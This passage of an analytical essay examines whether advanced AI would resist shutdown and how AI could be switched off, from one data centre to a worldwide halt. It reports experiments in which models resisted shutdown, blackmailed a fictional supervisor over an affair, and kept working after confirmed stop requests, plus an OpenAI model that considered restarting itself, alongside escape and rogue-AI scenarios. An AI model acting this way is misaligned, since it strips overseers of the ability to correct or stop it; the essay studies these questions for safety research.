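Dependence can make people unwilling to shut an AI down. Premise 3 concerns a different obstacle, the AI's own power to resist, which is supposed to grow with its capability. But power to resist matters only if the AI uses it. A head cashier could empty the bank's safe on any night of the year, and the bank relies largely on her not wanting to. An AI prevents its own shutdown only if it tries to and succeeds:

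chance of preventing shutdown = chance that it tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

If a later model is fifty times more likely to succeed at resisting shutdown but fifty times less likely to try, the chance of successful resistance stays the same. The argument therefore holds only if the ability to resist rises faster than the disposition to resist falls.

### Why staying on serves most goals

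The usual argument that an AI would resist shutdown is called instrumental convergence. It goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and to Bostrom (2012), and it has four steps.

1. An AI acts to achieve some goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, the AI is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running.
3. A capable AI can work this out, so it treats staying on as a means to its goal.
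4. When people try to shut it down, it therefore tries to stop them.

On this argument, an AI could resist being shut down without fearing death or disliking people. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." "Convergence" refers to the idea that AIs with quite different goals would all arrive at the same means.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. The later steps are less secure, because an action can help with a goal and still not be worth taking. For example, more money would help a doctor with most of what she wants, but very few doctors rob their patients to get it.

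### Thornley's theorem

Thornley (2024) made the reasoning exact in *The shutdown problem*. The problem is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent this, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero easily meets these conditions because it does not represent the possibility of being switched off. The problem is harder for an agent that understands it can be switched off and can influence whether that happens.

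Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Suppose the agent values the outcome of staying on at 100 and the outcome of shutdown at 20. The chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes and 90% if it encourages people to press it. Leaving the button alone is then worth 60 on average, interfering is worth 92 and encouraging a press is worth 28, so the agent interferes. The theorem generalises this result. An agent that prefers the outcomes of staying on will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and an agent that prefers the outcomes of shutdown will reliably try to bring it about. "Prefers" means only that the agent acts as though it had preferences.

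The proof assumes six things about the agent, most of which look like ordinary good sense:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It favours a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- Moving probability between two equally good outcomes makes no difference to it.
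- It does not mind tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.

The theorem leaves open whether the agent prefers to stay on. A second result suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference between staying on and being shut down. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. If it always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, and can rank every pair of outcomes, it can be indifferent between a short life and a long one in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

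A third result covers the usual case, in which an agent has to give something up to interfere with its shutdown. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow. But an agent that patient would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would lose it 101 tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up to stay on. Because patience is part of what makes an agent useful, this is the best theoretical reason to think that the disposition to resist might grow along with ability.

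### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some AIs will resist shutdown in some situations. But he doubts the much stronger claim that it is hard to build a competent AI that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Arguments that AI may cause human extinction rely on this stronger claim.

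He argues that instrumental convergence falls short of this claim in two ways. First, an AI may have many goals, and a means that serves one may harm another. An AI that wants to finish a report and to respect its user's wishes gains something by staying on but loses something by disobeying. We cannot tell which it will choose until we know everything it cares about and how much weight each thing has. Second, even if staying on serves most goals in most situations, the argument has to hold in the particular situations where staying on leads to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would wreck a great many goals. Someone could assume that the AI places no value on human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh it, but that strong assumption needs its own defence.

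Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything, whereas a shutdown normally begins with a request. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and prefers eating it to dropping it, until its owner tells it to drop it. A request can change an agent's preferences in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, since people rarely order an emergency stop for no reason. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will object to tampering with the button after they have asked it to stop, so it violates the last of Thornley's six conditions.

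Thorstad also rejects a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) about situations that an AI never met in training. They assume that the AI is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training. Only a small minority of those sets favour shutdown in a new situation, because the AI could favour many other states instead. Thorstad replies that AIs do not learn like this. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned something about theft.

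These objections seem right, and they show that no theorem establishes that advanced AI will resist. But the argument about the window requires only that an AI would resist when shutdown is warranted, which is a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Most of the situations where shutdown is warranted will not be heading for catastrophe. In an earlier example, a three-month suspension was warranted once the chance of catastrophe passed 1.25%. Operators who acted at that threshold would suspend about 79 harmless models for every dangerous one. An AI that understood this would treat their request as only weak evidence that it was dangerous, and it might well be confident that it was harmless.

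Whether an AI would resist shutdown also depends on what it knows. Suppose an AI that fully shares its user's aims is about to clean up a computer. The cleanup is worth 10 if the user has backed up the files and −10 if not. She can't remember and thinks a backup is only 40% likely, so she would switch the AI off if it waited for her. If the AI has checked and found the backup, it serves her aims better by going ahead without waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses cases like this and shows that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less. A highly capable AI will often know things its operators don't, or wrongly believe that it does, so we cannot count on humility to make it defer.

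An AI with an aversion to disobeying would not have this problem. Thornley had already considered training such an aversion into an agent, but he worries that it might be too narrow or too weak. No simple formula defines interference with a shutdown, so the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds its trainers thought of. The aversion might also hold throughout training but fail when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity to disobey. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop, which is much worse than being imperfectly obedient. Neither can settle the matter by argument, because it depends on what models actually learn in training.

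### The experiments of 2025

In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad considers a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

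Clearer instructions reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that this applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind then also explained to three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and none resisted, even when told that a more capable system would replace them.

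Thorstad concludes that the study gives little reason to expect resistance when a catastrophe is at stake. It covered one task, in which nobody could be harmed, and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. The natural reading is that the models were trying to finish the maths problems and had received conflicting instructions. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence can agree and still be worried, because the argument doesn't depend on models valuing survival for its own sake. Shutdown would have kept the models from finishing their task, so they acted to prevent it until they were told firmly enough that shutdown mattered more. On this view, the clearer wording outweighed the reason to resist but did not remove it. If a model acquired a strong goal during training rather than from its instructions, a sentence in the instructions might not be enough to prevent resistance.

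### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all of those models. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven newer ones in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks and looked at what the model did next. The model could ask for a digital signature check, which showed whether the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of the seven models, 150 tasks (50 from each of three collections), six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption.

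Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the collection. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, the collection with the most failures. The table's last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in a file or other data the model was reading, and the model was wrong to stop.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
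|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In this test, the disposition to resist shutdown did not simply rise with capability. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the most capable models tested, but with the check available, neither failed to stop in more than 0.3% of cases in any collection. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, had the highest rate. In the 2025 experiment, the most capable models resisted most, so the pattern seems to have reversed, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

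The results without a signature check are harder to interpret. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests, but it also ignored 31 of the 32 fakes, which looks more like caution about strangers than an attempt to keep running. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. That would be a serious weakness in a model guarding a computer network, because an attacker could switch it off just by asking. If operators can prove who they are, a model can be trained to obey them and ignore everyone else.

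Doubts about the sender did not cause all the failures. In the recordings of real programmers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When a message told Kimi K3 that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

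Biyani and colleagues measured only whether a model stops when asked. They blocked any commands the models issued, and the models could not interfere with the shutdown mechanism, unlike in the maths experiment. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking would have had a perfect score. The tests also covered only goals that came from the task, not any that a model might have picked up in training.

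Evidence from ordinary use is scarce. In one case at OpenAI, an internal model working as a research assistant read in a staff chat that a system update would shut down its running copy. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure, the model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It saved notes for a handover, warned a researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard this as misalignment, but said that a model that thinks about and prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

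The model behaved much like a conscientious employee and checked with a person before doing anything important. Still, the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts arose during routine work, when nobody had set up a test or given the model a reason to keep running. The model's other dispositions then overrode that reasoning.

### How able they are

An operator can normally end an AI's process from outside, even when the model ignores a request to stop, so an 11.7% rate of disobedience does not mean that 11.7% of shutdowns would fail. Disobedience becomes a serious problem when the AI can interfere with the people or equipment that would stop it.

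The skills an AI would need to resist being shut down have grown quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the best at hacking of any models it had released.

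Breaking into a computer is easier than staying on against the will of whoever controls the power supply. OpenAI was able to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Whether an AI could resist shutdown also depends on the defences around it. OpenAI responded to Astra's abilities by isolating it more strictly, encrypting its saved versions, and monitoring everything it does inside the company. However, OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company regards training a model to behave well as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, so a lot depends on the model's disposition.

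### Training an AI to want shutdown, or not to mind it

By the second half of Thornley's theorem, an agent that prefers shutdown tries to bring it about. Conitzer proposes using this by making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second goal, which it would pursue only if it could not get itself shut down.

The AI would run inside two nested enclosures. The inner one is deliberately weak, with an off switch just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. An AI of modest ability keeps working because it cannot reach the switch. If an AI is capable enough to be dangerous, it can get out of the inner enclosure, and it then switches itself off. The builders would have to provide an exit to match every ability that worries them. For example, if they fear that the AI might gain free access to the internet, they can set up a website that shuts it down as soon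 as it visits. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

The arrangement helps with the window because nobody has to notice the danger or decide anything, so the response lag for that one model would be close to zero. It also deals with the worry that people might recognise the danger and still prefer to keep the benefits.

Conitzer is frank about its weaknesses. His attempt at a proof needs four assumptions:

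- Every dangerous ability comes with an easier exit from the inner enclosure, which means that the builders have thought of all the dangers.
- Abilities grow in small enough steps that developers try out a model able to reach the switch before they build one that is dangerous.
- The AI really does go straight to the switch. Training that rewards it for completing every task might lead it to finish its work first.
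- People stop building stronger systems once the valve has opened.

The last assumption may be the least realistic. A company that has spent billions on a model will be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure and turn the model back on.

The AI might also seek shutdown in harmful ways, such as by manipulating people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), who proposed a similar idea earlier in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, discuss this objection and consider it less serious than it looks. Another problem is that if a valve stays closed for years while the economy comes to rely on the AI, and the AI then finds the way out, everyone who depends on it loses it without warning. Older versions might not be a safe fallback, because if the AI learned how to get out from a widely reported discovery, they could use that discovery too.

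Thornley prefers an agent that is neutral about how long it runs. It would choose the better of two outcomes that last equally long, but would have no preference between running for a short time and a long time, and so no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to behave almost exactly like this in small grid-based games where they collected coins. He objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. If an agent could collect 1 coin in a short game or 9 in a long one, a neutral agent would choose each length half the time and average 5, while an ordinary agent would get 9. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and thinks that exaggerated fears of resistance could lead developers to accept it unnecessarily.

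The loss may be smaller in practice than in the game, because an operator who wants an agent to work for longer can leave it running, so the agent doesn't have to arrange this itself. The loss is largest when only the agent can see that more time would be valuable, but that is also when its operators most need it not to act on its judgement alone. The larger uncertainty is whether a method that works in a small game will work in a frontier model.

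### How much time better training could buy

Suppose people will tolerate at most a 1% chance that a model prevents its own shutdown, and that an attempt would have a 1% chance of succeeding today, doubling every four months. If the model has a 20% chance of trying, it reaches the limit after about nine months, when an attempt would succeed 5% of the time. If better training cuts that 20% to 2%, the model reaches the limit after about 23 months. If training cuts it to 0.5%, the model never reaches the limit, even if every attempt would succeed.

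Training can delay the feasibility limit while ability grows, and it could in principle remove the part of the limit that comes from resistance. The improvement from 20% to 2% delays the limit by about 13 months here, but by only about three months if ability doubles every month. Part of the improvement appears to require little effort. Giving Kimi K3 a way to verify a request and telling it how to use it cut its failures on Terminal-Bench from 29% to 4%.

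It is harder to tell how well training has worked. About 600 tests without a failure would normally be enough to show that a failure rate is below 0.5%. Biyani and colleagues ran far more, but only in situations where resistance could achieve nothing. The important case is one where resistance would work, and nobody can safely set that up for a very capable model. Models also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Developers might therefore delay the limit by years without being able to prove it, and people who cannot rely on the delay would still have reason to act as though the limit were close.

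Training to accept shutdown also affects only the models that receive it. For a shutdown of one company's systems, that company's own training may be enough. A shutdown of all frontier AI would have to work on the least obedient model able to resist, whoever built it. If that model is open-weight, anyone with the weights can remove its obedience with further training.

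## What can be switched off, from one data centre to the whole world

An AI that ignores a request to stop still needs chips, electricity and usually a network connection, and people can take these away. How hard this is depends on how many places the AI runs in and who controls them. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, who says a local kill switch is "probably technically trivial", since someone can just unplug a cable, but doing the same worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

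The table sets out the levels in between. The times for the larger shutdowns are rough guesses, because nobody has attempted them.

| Target | Who could stop it | Means | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Its operator | Cut the power or the network | Minutes | Other work on the same machines |
| One model whose weights only the developer holds | The developer, perhaps under a government order | Halt the servers | Hours | Small while customers have substitutes |
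| One open-weight model | Nobody | None that reaches every copy | – | – |
| All frontier developers in one country | The national government | Emergency order or new law | Days to months | Lost output, and ground lost to other countries |
| All frontier AI | A coalition that includes the US and China | Treaty and control of chips | Probably years | The benefits of better AI, and perhaps of existing AI |
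| An AI that has spread without permission | Nobody reliably | Attacks on hardware, networks or the AI itself | Unknown | Possibly the internet and power grids |

### Data centres and companies

An operator can cut the power to a data centre without understanding what the AI is doing. Large data centres have batteries and diesel generators that take over when the outside supply fails, so the person shutting one down has to be the operator or someone else with access to the building. The operator also has to know where else the AI is running. Cloud software usually moves work to other machines when some fail, so switching off one site may send the AI's work to another.

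A developer that has kept a model's weights to itself can halt every copy within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It can shut down all its systems the same way, but if its engineers rely on its models to run its servers, they also need a way to work without them. The decision usually takes longer than the shutdown itself. OpenAI's 54-day delay in stopping its agents fits this, since the company had the technical means throughout. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies already in place "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

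### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page and cancel the licence, but the copies on other people's computers remain. A government could order websites and cloud companies on its territory to stop offering the model, which would make it harder to find and to run on a large scale. Anyone who already had the file and a few suitable chips could keep running it. A ban on open-weight models would stop only later releases. Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

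The loss of control matters more the closer open-weight models are to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

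Other measures give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry (2026) finds a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

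These lags limit what a company can achieve by withdrawing its own model. Suppose it releases a closed model on 1 January, evidence that warrants a shutdown emerges on 1 March, and an open-weight model catches up after four months, on 1 May. A company as slow as OpenAI was in 2026 would act on 24 April, a week before anyone could download something equally capable. If the danger is hacking, the company might have two or three more months. It would also have more time if the evidence came from tests before release, because companies may reach a given score privately before the public sees it, as Raschka notes.

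Some open-weight models already have abilities that worry security experts. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could study published fixes to the Firefox browser and write working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. That may not be dangerous enough to warrant shutting GLM-5.3 down, but nobody could shut it down even if it were.

### One country stopping alone

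A national government has authority over every developer in its territory and can find their large data centres. An order stopping all American frontier developers would be harder to sustain than the June 2026 order to Anthropic, because several rich companies could challenge it in court together and the government would have to give up models its own agencies use.

A pause by the US alone would also buy only limited time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, first published in November 2025, estimates that it might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the US and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Six months may now be too generous, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind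 by Raschka's measure. But reaching the level at which the Americans stopped is easier than going beyond it, and Chinese developers would no longer have new American models to learn from. If the danger begins well above today's frontier, a pause by one country would delay it by more than the lag.

Open-weight models lower both the cost *K* of a national shutdown and *q*, the chance that the shutdown averts the harm. Americans who lost access to every closed model could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and do much of the same work.

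### Why those who can stop may not want to

Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned" to use it. A company that stops loses customers to competitors, and a country that stops may lose a military advantage. Each bears the whole loss itself, although everyone benefits from the lower risk.

An invented example shows when this prevents a shutdown. Two developers are working on dangerous systems, and a catastrophe would bring each of them a loss of 100. The probability of a catastrophe is 20% if both continue, 15% if only one does and zero if both stop. Each developer makes a profit of 10 by continuing.

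A developer that stops gives up 10. Stopping cuts its expected loss by 5 if its rival continues and by 15 if its rival stops, so it does better by stopping only if its rival stops too. Both are better off if both stop, but neither will go first. With these figures, a developer should stop only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will.

On this account, developers may fail to stop because they don't trust one another, even if none of them is reckless. Inspections that let each check on the others could be enough to change what they do. In September 2026, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed Amodei's call to slow down, but a public statement is easy to make and gives a rival little reason to be more than 50% confident that the speaker will follow through.

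Trust would not be enough if developers cared less about the catastrophe. Suppose each counts only half of the loss, because the rest falls on other people. Even a developer certain that its rival has stopped would then avoid a loss of only 7.5 by stopping too, and would give up 10, so it continues. In that case only a government can stop the companies, and governments face the same problem with each other.

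### A worldwide halt

The most detailed plan for solving this problem between countries comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance distinguishes building an "off switch" for AI from using it, which it calls a "halt". Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament that governments lacked the political will for a halt but needed the option (testimony on openparliament.ca).

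The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is the basis of Barnett's plan to ban large training runs while existing models keep running. A coalition led by the US and China would administer the agreement. Its main rules concern the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring.
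- Smaller training runs are free of restrictions.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the rules.

These limits are strict. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the ban starts at 10²⁴, a hundredth of that. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

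The plan depends on chips because they are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Code and ideas can be emailed, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Barnett, who also worked on the proposed agreement, points out that a small number of factories make almost all of these chips, and that those factories buy their high-bandwidth memory and most advanced machinery from a few suppliers. Inspectors could therefore record new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find, and the coalition would have to look for them using purchase records, informants, surprise inspections and data on electricity use.

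The limit of 16 chips gives inspectors a margin. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps half of that. At this rate, someone with 16 hidden chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But a hundred groups with 16 chips each could get there in two weeks if they trained one model together as efficiently as a single large data centre. Barnett calls this distributed training and suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic it would cause.

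### How the limits wear away

Each year, developers find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on operations permits increasingly capable models. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times, based on a 2024 study, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times.

| Fall in operations needed, per year | Time until 10²⁴ operations can do what now takes 10²⁶ |
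|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

A coalition that kept its limit at 10²⁴ would have between one and seven years before people could legally train models equivalent to today's largest. It could lower the limit, but then it would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware, though they acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea.

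Steady averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes an even larger share of past gains to the switch from an older design to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Another such discovery could undermine the limit with little warning.

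In the same study, efficiency appears to have improved far less for small training runs, perhaps only 20-fold in a decade at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with a common estimate of 22,000-fold overall. This might be better news for inspectors, since it could mean that people with a few hidden chips will gain little from new methods. But a single H100 gets through 10¹⁶ operations in less than a minute, so we can infer little from this result about 16 of them running for months.

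Hardware spreads too, through ordinary sales, smuggling and perhaps stockpiling by governments that expect a ban. Barnett stresses that the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips. If the world's stock doubles while the untracked share falls from 2% to 1.5%, the number of untracked chips still rises by 50%.

One trend makes enforcement easier. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the number of operations used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A developer trying to get ahead of everyone else therefore needs ever larger data centres, which are hard to hide. But each year it becomes harder to keep others from reaching a level that somebody has already reached.

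### Verification, cheating and China

Scher and colleagues raise most of the objections to their proposed agreement themselves. They accept that it would mean giving up some benefits of AI, hurting financial markets, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and ending the American lead. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they think whoever built superintelligence first would have far more power to abuse.

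Verification is the hardest of these problems, because even a government that is complying may be unable to prove it. The US and China both have military computing sites that they would not want the other to see, and each would suspect the other of hiding chips there. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might give itself away. This check would stop working once AI could do the research.

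A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors. Because the agreement leaves chips and factories in place, it could then start a banned training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle both, which might give the rest of the world a decade or more of warning, but decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI. They rely on monitoring and enforcement to deter a breach. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could escalate and, like Yudkowsky's airstrikes, risk war.

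Rivalry with China affects the plan in two opposite ways. When the American lead is only a few months, the US gives up less by agreeing to stop. But a small secret project could then be enough to put either side ahead, so each has more to gain from cheating and more to fear from the other's cheating. The example of the two developers suggests that an agreement could survive this if inspections gave each side enough confidence in the other, even without certainty. It also suggests that an agreement is unlikely if either government thinks catastrophe is improbable or would mostly harm others.

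The proposal has also become weaker since it was written. Scher and colleagues judged that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, and they wanted the halt to begin before anyone had trained an AI able to automate AI research. A year later, METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models have passed the company's early warning threshold for that ability. If someone has trained such an AI, the coalition would have to control who runs it as well as count large training runs.

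### An AI that has spread without permission

All these shutdowns depend on people knowing where the AI is running, or at least who is responsible for it. They would know neither if the AI had copied itself onto computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts that might work worldwide and that the US might be able to use alone at short notice. He assumed that the AI threatened the survival of the government or of humanity.

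The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which causes a sudden voltage in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But it would be close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. These would have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere has to recover after each one.

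Nobody can tell how well this would work without trying it. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and many large computing centres may have similar protection. The electricity grid is more exposed, so the attack might leave people without power while the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers would also have trouble telling the attack apart from a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer points out that if the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they could cut the power to those instead.

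A second possibility is to shut down the internet so that the AI could no longer spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three methods.

- **Routing.** The largest network companies tell other networks which paths to use. If they all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US would need control of nearly all of them simultaneously, and many are foreign.
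- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the US, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all of them stopped, most names would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. An AI could keep using the numerical addresses.
- **Cables.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are over 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would get through.

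Each of these would disrupt banks, emergency services, industrial control systems and armed forces. People would still have to remove the AI from the computers it had already reached, and they would have to organise that work without the internet.

The last option is to send other software after the AI. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the AI's copies. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, partly because defenders could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But nobody has built them. A tightly controlled hunter might be too limited to defeat the rogue AI, and one with more freedom might become a second AI that nobody could stop. The hunter would also need a working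 network to reach its target, so an internet shutdown would have to come afterwards.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. His preliminary study excludes local measures and anything that needs long coordination with other countries, so his conclusion applies to one country improvising in a crisis. He thinks governments that had planned together could instead rely on many quick local shutdowns.

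Such shutdowns might work better than the global options suggest, because each running copy of a frontier model needs several powerful chips, and most of these chips are in data centres that their operators can search. Without them, an AI would have to survive on scattered smaller machines. It is uncertain how long this advantage will last. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier, so an AI that could make a smaller version of itself might not need the data centres for long.

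### What officials lacked in RAND's exercise

RAND has also tested how American decision-makers might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from the spring of 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

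The participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They could not do both, but they found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of essential services.

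They also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk without shutting down everything, but found no good way to do it. They did not know which machines were vulnerable, which infrastructure to unplug first or how to coordinate with the many companies involved, some of them foreign. They also lacked a prepared plan, backup communications and enough people in government able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly. Some thought off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, because an AI that had taken over a robot's software could ignore a command to stop. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the story.

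The exercise is better at revealing such gaps than at predicting what a government would do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, and only the fourth session consisted entirely of officials. The designers also chose a scenario in which the AI had already escaped. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have since taken part in similar sessions, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

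The story was more favourable than reality in one respect, because the participants learned who was responsible after a week. In July 2026, OpenAI took 11 days from the first attacks on outside companies to realise that its own agents had carried them out, even though it had the agents' records and nobody was trying to hide them.

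## How long the window lasts at different speeds of AI progress

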